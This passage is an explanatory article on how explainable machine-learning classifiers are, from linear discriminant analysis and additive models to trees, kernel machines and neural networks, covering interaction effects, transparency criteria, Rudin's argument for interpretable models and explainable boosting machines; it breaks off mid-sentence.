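# How explainable are machine-learning classifiers? From linear discriminant analysis to multi-layer neural networks

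## Classifiers from linear discriminant analysis to multi-layer networks

A classifier is a function that assigns a case to a class based on the case's measured features. A lender's classifier takes an applicant's income, debts and payment record and returns "grant" or "refuse"; a hospital's takes laboratory values and returns "high risk" or "low risk". In machine learning, an analyst chooses a family of functions instead of writing one by hand, and a training algorithm searches that family for a function that fits past cases whose classes are known.

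People who use a classifier or are subject to its decisions often want to know the reasons for those decisions. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, describe two motives. Scientists, doctors and policy-makers want the knowledge a model has extracted from data, and auditors want to check its predictions, for instance for fairness or under pressure from regulators. How well a classifier serves either purpose seems to depend on its family. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, note that the literature often places decision trees and linear models at the readable end of a spectrum and deep neural networks at the other. Judging that ranking requires looking at the functions these models compute.

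Almost all of these classifiers use a score function f and a threshold. The function turns the features x = (x₁, …, xₚ) into a single number, and the classifier assigns class 1 if f(x) ≥ 0 and class 2 otherwise. Subtracting a constant from the score moves any other threshold to zero. The families of classifiers differ in the formula for f.

### Linear scores

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from an assumption about the data. Within each class the features follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The classes have different means, μ₁ and μ₂, but they share one covariance matrix Σ, the table that holds each feature's variance and its covariance with every other feature. Write π₁ and π₂ for the share of each class in the population. Bayes' rule then gives the log of the odds that a case with features x belongs to class 1:

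log(π₁/π₂) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₂)

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x twice, with opposite signs. It cancels, because both classes have the same Σ, and only terms of first order in x remain. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *Linear discriminant analysis*, carry out the algebra in full. With the classes numbered as above, the result is

f(x) = wᵀx + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ + b

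w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

b = ½μ₂ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₂ − ½μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ + log(π₁/π₂)

Training therefore consists of counting the cases in each class, averaging their features, pooling their covariances and inserting these estimates into the formula, with no search. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, also explains the rule geometrically. LDA picks the class whose mean is closer to the case, after adjusting for how common each class is and measuring distance relative to the spread and correlation of the features. Shashua (2009) proves in *Introduction to Machine Learning* that when the two classes are equally common, the boundary is a flat surface through the midpoint between the means.

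The boundary is flat because the classes share a covariance matrix. If each class has its own, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the score contains products such as x₁x₂. This classifier is called quadratic discriminant analysis.

From an LDA score a reader can take one weight per feature. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the score by w₁, whatever values the other features have. (Whether the weight also shows that x₁ itself carries information about the class is a harder question, since Σ⁻¹ makes every weight depend on the other features in the model.)

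Logistic regression uses the same form of linear score as LDA but fits it differently. It models the probability of class 1 as 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) and chooses w and b to make the observed classes as likely as possible. No closed formula gives these values, so an algorithm approximates them step by step. Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the features are distributed. According to Penn State's course notes, *Connection between LDA and logistic regression*, LDA uses the data more efficiently when its Gaussian assumption holds, while logistic regression is more robust to outliers and non-Gaussian data. The notes add that the two often give similar results in practice.

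A simulation in the same notes shows how similar the results of LDA and logistic regression can be. It has one feature and two equally common classes, each a mixture of two normal distributions, so LDA's assumption that each class is normally distributed is false. From 2,000 training cases per class, LDA estimated means of −1.1948 and 0.8224 and a variance of 1.5268. Inserting these in the formulas above gives a score of about −0.246 − 1.321x, while logistic regression arrived at −0.329 − 1.328x. The boundaries are at −0.186 for LDA and −0.248 for logistic regression, with error rates on test data of 23.15% and 22.05%. The best possible cut-off for these classes is −0.775, with an error rate of 17.65%. Both formulas are easy to read and nearly identical, but both put the boundary in the wrong place, so a readable model can still be wrong about the data.

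In logistic regression, each feature has a separate effect on the score, which is the log of the odds. One more unit of x₁ multiplies the odds by e^(w₁), whatever the values of the other features. Its effect on the probability does depend on those values, because they help determine the applicant's starting score. If w₁ = 1, for example, one more unit of x₁ raises the probability from 4.7% to 11.9% for an applicant with a score of −3, and from 50% to 73.1% for an applicant with a score of 0.

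### Additive scores

A linear score forces every feature to act along a straight line. A generalized additive model, or additive model for short, drops this requirement and keeps the sum:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each fⱼ is a function of one feature, and training determines its shape, for example by fitting splines or small trees. LDA and logistic regression are the special case in which every fⱼ(xⱼ) is wⱼxⱼ. In a lending model, the curve for debt might stay flat up to a moderate amount of debt and then drop steeply, which a single weight could not express.

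The reader of an additive model looks at p curves instead of p weights. The curves are useful because they hold for every case. Moving x₁ from one value to another changes the score by the difference in height between the two corresponding points on f₁, regardless of the other features' values. In this sense, linear and additive models give each feature a separate contribution to the score.

### Scores in which features act together

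A decision tree classifies inputs through a series of tests rather than a sum. It consists of a root, branching points that each test one feature, and leaves that hold the outcome. In the formal definition that Barceló and colleagues use, every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, whose label is the class. A reader can explain a decision by listing the tests on the path. For example, an applicant is refused because their income is below 30,000 and their debt is above 10,000. But this debt test applies only to applicants whose income has sent them down that branch. On another branch, debt may have a different cut-off or not matter.

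A tree ensemble adds up many trees:

f(x) = b + T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₘ(x)

where each T(x) is the number in the leaf that x reaches. Random forests average trees that an algorithm has grown on random resamples of the data; boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones leave. Any single tree in the ensemble is as readable as before. The decision, however, comes from the total over perhaps hundreds of them, and no one path accounts for it. There is an instructive exception. If every tree has just one test, each T depends on just one feature, and collecting the trees that share a feature turns the sum into something like an additive model. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses this case to show how a family with a reputation for opacity can contain readable members.

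The kernel support vector machine builds its score out of training cases. Call these cases z₁, …, zₙ, with labels y of +1 or −1. Then, as in scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*,

f(x) = α₁y₁K(z₁, x) + … + αₙyₙK(zₙ, x) + b

The kernel K measures how similar two cases are, and the α's are non-negative weights that training sets. Many of them come out as zero. The cases that keep a positive weight are the support vectors, and they alone affect the score. With the linear kernel, K(z, x) = zᵀx, the whole sum collapses into an ordinary linear score, and each feature gets its weight back. A popular alternative is the radial basis function kernel, K(z, x) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With two features this kernel equals

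exp(−γ(x₁ − z₁)²) × exp(−γ(x₂ − z₂)²)

where z₁ and z₂ now stand for the two features of a single training case. The similarity in one feature multiplies the similarity in the other, so a case that is far away in x₂ contributes almost nothing however well it matches in x₁. A reader of such a machine can see which past cases matter and how much. The formula holds no weight for a feature.

The last family is the multi-layer network. Its simplest member has one hidden layer of m units, and each unit computes a linear score of its own and replaces negative values with zero:

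hₖ(x) = max(0, aₖᵀx + cₖ)

f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + vₘhₘ(x) + b

Engineers call the operation max(0, ·) a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Deeper networks feed the values h into another layer of the same kind. Without the hidden layer, the network is a perceptron, which has the same linear form as LDA. The clipping at zero makes the network nonlinear. For a given input, some hidden units are active and the rest output zero. As long as the same units stay active, the score is linear, and the weight of x₁ is the sum of vₖaₖ₁ over the active units, where aₖ₁ is the weight of x₁ in unit k. But all the features together determine which units are active, so a change in x₂ can switch a unit off and change the weight of x₁. Ten hidden units allow up to 1,024 patterns of activity, though some may never occur. In large networks a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*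 concludes that no person can follow the exact mapping from input to output.

### What an interaction is

The logical function AND is a minimal example of features acting together. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A tree with two tests can compute AND, and so can a single hidden unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). An additive formula f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + b cannot, because switching x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by the same amount whatever the value of x₂. In AND, that switch changes the output by 1 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect when x₂ is 0.

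An additive formula can still reproduce part of a model's output. The interaction is the rest, the part that no sum of functions of fewer features can reproduce. Calculating it requires knowing how often each input occurs. Suppose the two features are independent and each takes the value 1 half of the time. The output then averages 1/4, since only one of the four equally common inputs produces a 1. When x₁ = 1 the average is 1/2, which is 1/4 above the overall mean, so the separate effect of x₁ = 1 is +1/4. When x₁ = 0 the average is 0, so the effect is −1/4. The same holds for x₂. Subtracting the overall mean and these separate effects from the output leaves the interaction.

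| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Mean | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |

At (1,1) the output of 1 splits into four parts of 1/4 each: the mean, the separate effect of each feature, and the interaction. The two separate effects account for two thirds of the variance of the output and the interaction for one third, even though AND looks like a pure case of two features working jointly.

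The split between separate effects and interaction could seem arbitrary without a rule for what counts as interaction. AND, for example, is also the product x₁x₂, which seems to be all interaction with no separate effects. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) write one function of two such features in four ways that give identical outputs but contradictory impressions of what each feature does. They therefore count as interaction only the variance that smaller sets of features cannot account for, and the table follows this rule. Under it, AND and OR (output 1 when at least one feature is 1) have interactions of the same size with opposite signs.

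The rule gives a unique split only for a fixed distribution of the inputs. If each feature equals 1 with probability 0.9, still independently, AND remains the same function, but its mean rises to 0.81, each separate effect at (1,1) shrinks to 0.09, and the interaction there is 0.01. The general decomposition covers how to carry out the split for many features and for features that depend on one another.

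*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that neither interaction nor correlation between features implies the other. Income and debt may rise together across a lender's applicants while each adds an amount to the score that doesn't depend on the other. The two features in the AND example are independent but interact. LDA's weights account for correlations between features through Σ, but its score contains no interactions.

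Whether a classifier is additive also depends on whether one means its score or its decision. The linear score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive at (1,1) and negative at the other three inputs, so a linear classifier can compute AND without error. The score is additive, but thresholding it gives the decision, written as 0 or 1, the interaction shown in the table, much as the logistic curve did with probabilities. Some decisions cannot be produced by thresholding an additive score. Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one feature is 1, would need non-negative scores at (0,1) and (1,0) and negative scores at (0,0) and (1,1). In an additive model these two pairs of scores must have the same sum, so no such score exists.

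### Transparent models, post-hoc explanations and two scopes

Authors use the terms "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Murdoch and colleagues use "interpretable" for the whole field, and mention that some of the literature uses the heading "explainable AI". They divide the field into model-based methods, which constrain the form of a model so that it readily gives insight, and post hoc methods, which extract information from a trained model. *Methods Overview* makes a similar division between interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. Other writers reserve "interpretable" for models that people can read directly and "explainable" for models that need a separate method. Barceló and colleagues call one family of models more interpretable than another when certain questions about its individual decisions take less computation to answer.

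Here, "explainable" covers every way of making a classifier's behaviour intelligible. A model is transparent if a person can read and follow its fitted form without a further method. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, without changing the model. Some post-hoc methods only measure how the model's output responds to altered inputs, so they work for any family of classifier. Others use the model's internals, such as the hidden units of a network.

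Transparency in this sense is a property of a particular fitted model, and it depends as much on the model's size as on its family. A linear score with five weights is transparent. If it has five thousand, a reader can still look up any one weight but can hardly follow the whole score. *Methods Overview* would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear models and very short trees, if for anything. The distinction between transparency and post-hoc methods is also not sharp. Expressing a logistic regression in terms of odds requires transforming its weights after training, and expressing it in terms of probabilities requires computing average effects over the data, a procedure that works equally well for a network.

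The other distinction is scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as how income affects the lender's decisions in general. The same model can be easy to explain at one scope and hard to explain at the other. For example, a tree that applies ten tests on every path has 1,024 leaves. Ten tests are enough to explain any single decision, but hardly anyone could understand the whole tree. With an additive score, local and global explanations are closely related, because the same curve determines how much income contributes to each applicant's score.

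## Ranking methods from transparent to opaque

The usual ranking of classifiers, from readable linear models and trees to opaque neural networks, often comes with the claim that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to understand. If that is right, anyone choosing a classifier has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model they can read.

### DARPA's chart

A chart from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, illustrates this view. In August 2016, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* presented prospective applicants with the agency's plan for a research programme on explanation, and the work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha published the chart with a progress report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019).

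The chart plots learning performance against explainability. Deep learning, meaning networks with many layers, is its example of high performance and low explainability, and decision trees are its example of low performance and high explainability. The chart also includes random forests, support vector machines, Bayesian networks, Markov models and several other statistical methods, but not LDA.

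Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional" and report no measurements to support where they place the methods. In the later slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek keeps that word in the chart's heading and dates its methods to about 2016. Gunning and Aha also word their claim cautiously, writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance and explainability, and that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable.

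In the same article, Gunning and Aha argue that explainability has to be assessed by how much explanations help a system's users, which requires experiments with those users. But the chart gives each family a position without specifying a user, a task or an explanation. It works better as a statement of the problem DARPA wanted to solve. The programme aimed to make methods more explainable while keeping their performance high, which would make little sense if the trade-off were unavoidable.

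### Three tests of transparency

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) replaces the single axis from transparent to opaque with three tests from Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

A model is simulatable if a person can think it through as a whole and work out its predictions unaided. This depends mostly on the model's size. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider a perceptron without hidden layers simulatable, but not a very long list of simple rules.

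Decomposability means that a person can understand every input, parameter and calculation in the model. A weight is understandable only if its input is, so a weight on "income" qualifies, but a weight on an elaborate formula that an engineer built from twenty other variables may not.

Algorithmic transparency is harder to define. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output, and they require that the model can be fully explored by mathematical analysis. Their example, however, concerns training. People can analyse how a linear model's error varies with its weights, but nobody can map this fully for a deep network. These two readings could give different verdicts on the same model.

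They then sort eleven families by the three tests. Besides the families already introduced, their table covers nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a case using the classes of the most similar past cases; rule-based learners, which produce if-then rules; and Bayesian models, which represent how the probabilities of variables depend on one another. It also has separate rows for convolutional networks, designed mainly for images, and recurrent networks, designed mainly for sequences.

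| Family | Tests a member can pass | What decides how many it passes | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | All three | Number of predictors and interactions | Not needed |
| Decision trees | All three | Size of the tree, readability of its features | Not needed |
| Nearest neighbours | All three | Number of variables, complexity of the similarity measure | Not needed |
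| Rule-based learners | All three | Number and length of rules | Not needed |
| Additive models | All three | Complexity of the curves and any added interactions | Not needed |
| Bayesian models | All three | Complexity of the variables and their links | Not needed |
| Tree ensembles | None | – | Simplification, feature relevance |
| Support vector machines | None | – | Simplification, local explanations |
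| Multi-layer networks | None | – | Simplification, feature relevance, visualisation |
| Convolutional networks | None | – | Feature relevance, visualisation |
| Recurrent networks | None | – | Feature relevance |

"Simplification" here means fitting a simpler model that imitates the original, and "feature relevance" means scoring how much each feature affects the output.

In the table, a tree loses simulatability and then decomposability as it grows, but it stays in the group that needs no post-hoc explanation. A network's rating does not improve as it gets smaller. Lipton had already objected to this kind of ranking by family because a very large linear model may be harder to follow than a small network.

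Some models are more transparent than the table's rating for their family. A support vector machine with a linear kernel computes an ordinary linear score, and an ensemble of one-test trees is an additive model, yet both belong to families that pass none of the criteria. Logistic regression can be less transparent than its rating. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge in their text that it may need visual aids for an audience without training, although their table lists post-hoc explanation as unnecessary for it. They define explainability relative to an audience, but a table with one entry per family can't show how it varies between audiences.

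Experts disagree about which families of methods are transparent and which are opaque. Gunning and Aha list probabilistic graphical models among the opaque methods. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count Bayesian models as transparent, though these are usually probabilistic graphical models.

### Five classifiers compared

Lipton's objection is easiest to check with specific models, such as LDA with 5 features and with 500, decision trees with 8 leaves and with 2,000, and a network with one hidden layer of 3 units. In this example, the network uses the same 5 features as the small LDA model, all features are understandable quantities such as income, and the trees are balanced, so the paths within each tree are about equally long.

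A linear score has one weight per feature, plus a constant. A binary decision tree has one fewer test than leaves. Each of the network's 3 hidden units has 5 weights and a constant, which makes 18 numbers. The output adds 3 weights and a constant, for a total of 22.

| Classifier | Size of the whole model | Work for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, 5 features | 6 numbers | 5 multiplications and a sum |
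| LDA, 500 features | 501 numbers | 500 multiplications and a sum |
| Tree, 8 leaves | 7 tests | 3 tests |
| Tree, 2,000 leaves | 1,999 tests | At most 11 tests |
| Network, 3 hidden units | 22 numbers | 18 multiplications, 4 sums, 3 clippings at zero |

The 8-leaf tree and the 5-feature LDA are clearly simulatable. The small network is too, though by a smaller margin, because anyone can compute its output with a pencil in a few minutes. Nobody can hold all of the large linear model's 501 weights or the large tree's 1,999 tests in mind at once. The small network therefore ranks above both on simulatability, the reverse of their order on the scale.

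The result changes again if the goal is to follow a single decision. The 2,000-leaf tree then needs at most 11 comparisons, fewer steps than the network and far fewer than the 500-feature LDA. (Counting steps is a crude measure, since a comparison with a cut-off is easier than a multiplication, but that only helps the tree.)

Decomposability favours the traditional order. Even the large LDA has a single weight for income, while in the network that weight depends on which hidden units are active. Suppose that each additional unit of income contributes 2 to the score through the first hidden unit, −3 through the second and 0.5 through the third:

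| Active units | Weight of income |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −2.5 |
| All three | −0.5 |

More income helps some applicants and hurts others. A patient reader can list all eight cases, but the number of possible patterns doubles with every hidden unit, while an extra feature in LDA adds only one weight. The large tree falls between the two, because each test is readable but different branches may compare debt with hundreds of different cut-offs.

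Both LDA models are algorithmically transparent on either reading of the term. Their weights come from a formula, although with 500 features the formula requires a covariance matrix with 125,250 distinct entries. The network is transparent on only one reading. Its function consists of at most eight linear pieces, which can be explored completely with mathematics, but training it means searching for weights with no general guarantee of finding the best ones. Standard algorithms also build the trees greedily, picking the best-looking test at each step without checking whether the finished tree is the best possible. If heuristic search counts against the network, it should also count to some extent against the trees.

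These cases also cast doubt on the view of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues that the tests are nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A person can simulate the three-unit network, but its weights have no fixed meaning and its training is a heuristic search. It seems better to treat the tests as separate properties, in which case there is no single order in which to rank the methods.

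### Attempts to measure the ranking

A few researchers have tried to measure explainability instead of judging it by intuition. In *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, Mullins (2019) argues geometrically for ranking linear classifiers first. He treats each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and defines an explanation of a decision as a ball that contains the point and lies entirely within one class. The ball gives a reason of the form "all cases in this neighbourhood get the same answer", and a larger ball gives a more general reason. The coverage at a point is the upper limit on the radius of such balls.

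If an applicant is one unit from a flat boundary, a ball centred 100 units from the boundary, on the perpendicular through the applicant, can have a radius of 99.5. This ball includes the applicant and stays on the applicant's side of the boundary. As the centre moves further out, the radius can grow without limit, so the coverage is infinite.

A tree that grants a loan only if two features both exceed their cut-offs has a corner-shaped "grant" region instead of one with a flat boundary. For an applicant one unit above each cut-off, the largest ball that fits inside this region and still reaches the applicant touches both walls and has a radius of 2 + √2, or about 3.41. This maximum radius shrinks towards zero as the applicant gets closer to the corner.

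Mullins proves that this difference is general. A classifier with more than one class has infinite coverage at every point off the boundary if and only if it is linear and has exactly two classes. The harder half of the proof uses the fact that balls of unlimited size sharing a point together contain a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) with that point on its edge. If this is possible at every point, there can be only two classes, and each must be a half-space.

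The theorem is sound, but it captures only part of what people mean by explainable. It holds in any number of dimensions, so LDA with 500 features ranks equal to LDA with 5. It also puts linear classifiers first without ordering the others, because the lowest coverage is zero for the two-test tree and for any larger tree whose class regions have such corners. The result also depends on the choice of balls. Mullins mentions an earlier method that uses boxes instead and prefers those with few conditions, such as "income above 30,000 and debt below 10,000". By that standard the order can reverse. If features can take any value and the box must contain no exceptions, the 8-leaf tree needs at most three conditions, but a linear score needs a limit on every feature with a non-zero weight, because any such feature left unrestricted could move far enough to flip the decision.

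In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions, random forests, boosted trees and multi-layer networks on synthetic and real data, and explained each with five post-hoc methods. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The main analysis covers 9,988 sets of ratings.

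The type of model accounted for about 28% of the variation in ratings of transparency, which the prompt described as how clearly the explanation reveals the model's inner workings. Logistic regression scored 0.94 points higher than boosted trees, 1.09 higher than random forests and 1.57 higher than networks, the order that the traditional scale would predict. Model type accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings of faithfulness, or how closely the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, and less than 2% for each of the other six qualities, including how understandable the explanation was overall. The choice of explanation method had a much larger effect, accounting for 81% of the variation in transparency ratings. The number of features had a modest effect. Synthetic datasets with 20 features received higher ratings than those with 60 or 100.

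This supports the scale less than it seems to, because every prompt named the type of model. GPT-5.4 may have rated networks lower because of their reputation, which it would have learned from the same literature that repeats the scale. Two other language models gave transparency ratings that correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.67 and 0.60, but they were given the same prompts. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared the ratings with those of 48 people and found good overall agreement. But those people saw only explanations of a network and of boosted trees for a single customer, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would also put logistic regression ahead.

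Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that no consistent and objective measure of interpretability works across different families of models, so they measure it only within each family and do not rank the families. Their benchmark covers nine regression methods and seven classification methods, all with a reputation for being readable, on 216 datasets. They count non-zero weights in linear models and nodes in trees. Lasso regression, which pushes weights towards zero during training, leaves fewer terms than ordinary linear regression. An algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree produces much smaller trees than the usual greedy method, with similar predictive performance. But a count of weights cannot be compared directly with a count of nodes, so they cannot settle whether the 5-feature LDA is easier to read than the 8-leaf tree.

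Billa and colleagues also label each method with the test it mainly satisfies: simulatability for trees, decomposability for logistic regression and additive models, and algorithmic transparency for nearest neighbours. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count all four as simulatable when the models are small enough. So even when authors use the same tests, a method's rank depends on which versions of it they have in mind. Other measures avoid this problem by assessing something different. Barceló and colleagues measure how much computation it takes to answer a fixed set of questions about a decision. Another measure is how well people predict what a model will do.

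### The scale as a default guide

Defenders of the scale can accept most of this, because they don't have to claim that every linear model is easier to follow than every network. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, present a version of the chart with rule sets, trees and linear models at the interpretable end and deep networks at the accurate end. They add that the chart assumes complex problems, and that simple models perform competitively on simpler ones. The scale then describes what usually happens when people use each family of models for the tasks it suits.

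The ranking is useful before training, when an analyst has to choose a family of methods and has no fitted model to inspect. A network chosen for a demanding task will rarely have as few as three hidden units. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues have networks with millions of parameters in mind when they call them black boxes, and networks of that size are opaque by all three tests. Linear scores keep their advantage in decomposability regardless of size.

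The scale's ranking of methods by explainability is a reasonable default until there is a specific model to examine. A bank choosing between an LDA with 500 features and a tree with 20 leaves learns more from counting the weights and tests, and asking who will read them, than from the reputation of either method. The scale's ranking by performance is a separate empirical claim that depends on comparisons of accuracy on the same data.

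## Models that can be read as built, and their accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the trade-off between accuracy and readability that DARPA's chart depicts. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans, bail or medical treatment, people should use models they can read directly instead of training opaque models and explaining them afterwards. Following this advice would lead to worse decisions if readable models made many more mistakes, so her case depends partly on their accuracy.

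### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that explanations of black-box models are not completely faithful to them. Suppose an analyst explains a lender's network with a simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model matched the network on every input, the lender could use it and discard the network. If it doesn't match, it misdescribes the network somewhere. For example, if the two models agree on 95% of 10,000 applicants, the other 500 get an explanation of a decision the network didn't make. Even when the models agree, the explanation can be wrong, because they can reach the same answer from different features. An explanation could cite income when the network had relied on something the lender can't legally use.

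Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, write that post-hoc explanations are generally incomplete. Such an explanation may name a few variables that mattered without showing how the model combined them. In a model made of if-then rules, the rule that an applicant satisfies is the full reason for the decision.

Even then, the applicant may not learn the whole reason. Zhong and colleagues want companies to be able to explain decisions without giving away their models, so they count an explanation as faithful if it includes every condition of the rule, even when it adds other conditions that the applicant meets. If a lender's rule is to refuse everyone with an income below 5,000, the lender may tell a 20-year-old that it refuses people with "income below 5,000 and age at most 20". The statement is true of the model, but most people would think age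 mattered.

Rudin's dilemma is hard to escape when the explanation is a model that covers every input, but it has less force against partial statements. For example, "You would have received the loan with 5,000 more in income" can be exactly true of a network while leaving out nearly everything about it. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that a faithful but incomplete explanation is often enough to expose a fault, and that a complete one can contain so much detail that the fault is hard to find. They also think Rudin's doubts apply better to methods that only observe inputs and outputs than to methods that use a model's internals. Their evidence is a test that other researchers ran on heatmap methods, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Some of these methods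 passed and others failed, so faithfulness has to be tested for each method. Rudin's argument is still a strong reason for caution, but it does not prove that post-hoc explanation must fail.

### Breiman's dilemma and the Rashomon set

The claim about accuracy is a reply to the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, which he called the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

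Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* with another idea from the same essay. Breiman had noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin argues that if many models perform nearly as well as the best one, some of them are likely to be simple.

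To make this precise, let F be a class of models, L(f) the average error of a model f, and f* the best model in F. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

The argument, which Rudin takes from work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, needs two conditions. First, the Rashomon set must contain a ball, meaning some model g and every model in F within a distance δ of it. Second, every model in F must have a simple model, also in F, within δ of it. The simple model within δ of g then lies inside the ball, so it belongs to the Rashomon set. If the set contains several such balls that don't overlap, each contains a different simple model.

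These conditions matter because even a million near-best models could all be complicated. Rudin expects a large share of the candidate models to be near-best because data are noisy, meaning that cases with identical features can have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data. Analysts then choose from a more restricted class, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

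Exclusive-or, which no additive score can reproduce, shows part of this effect. If the four inputs are equally common, the best additive classifier gets three of them right. Now suppose each outcome has the same chance of being reversed, whatever the input.

| Outcomes reversed | Error of exclusive-or | Error of best additive classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 25 points |
| 20% | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
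| 40% | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

With a tolerance of five points, the additive classifier enters the Rashomon set only in the last row, although it describes the data no better than before. Its extra mistakes all fall on the one input it gets wrong, where it errs 60% of the time, compared with 40% for exclusive-or. The average loss can therefore be small even when the loss for one group is large.

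Crook and colleagues object that Rudin had not rigorously justified her assumptions that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. Her later argument from noise supports the first assumption for noisy problems. The second still has to be checked for each dataset and class of simple models. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker where there is little noise.

She also thinks Breiman defined simplicity too narrowly. His simple models were linear models and the trees grown by CART, a 1984 algorithm he co-authored. CART chooses its tests greedily, so a good tree of the same size may exist even when CART finds a poor one. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which allows for additive models and for trees optimised as a whole. She says current algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even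 for large datasets.

A published comment on Breiman's essay had already raised this objection. Bruce Hoadley designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, and reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. Adjusting for interactions did not help. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had developed on the same data. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm. A single dataset and a network from around 2001 are not enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

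From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that included dispatchers' typed notes and cable data going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. By her account, the readable model led to better predictions, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset would not show.

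### How readable models are fitted

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model built from small trees. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how it is trained. For example, a lender might have records of 1,000 borrowers, 200 of whom defaulted, and want to score the risk of default.

The algorithm can start by giving everyone the same score, log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, which corresponds to a probability of 20%. It then computes each borrower's residual, the outcome minus the predicted probability. The residual is 0.8 for those who defaulted and −0.2 for the rest.

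Next, the algorithm fits a small tree to the residuals using only debt. Suppose the tree splits at 10,000. Of the 400 borrowers above the split, 140 defaulted, and of the 600 below it, 60 did. The average residual is +0.15 above the split and −0.10 below it. The algorithm adds only a small fraction of these values to the debt curve. At a learning rate of 0.05, the curve rises by 0.0075 above the split and falls by 0.005 below it.

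The algorithm then updates the residuals and does the same for income and every other feature before returning to debt. Training can take up to ten thousand iterations. Since each tree uses only one feature, the debt trees add up to a single debt curve, and likewise for the other features. If debt were the only feature and 10,000 the only split, the final curve would be about 0.77 above its starting point for high debt and 0.81 below it for low debt, which gives the observed default rates of 35% and 10%.

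The small steps and the rotation matter when features are correlated. If the algorithm finished the debt curve before starting on income, it would attribute to debt all the predictive power that the two features share. Schwartz and colleagues note that with small steps, the order of the features has little influence on the final model.

Single-feature curves can't express interactions, so an EBM can also include functions of two features:

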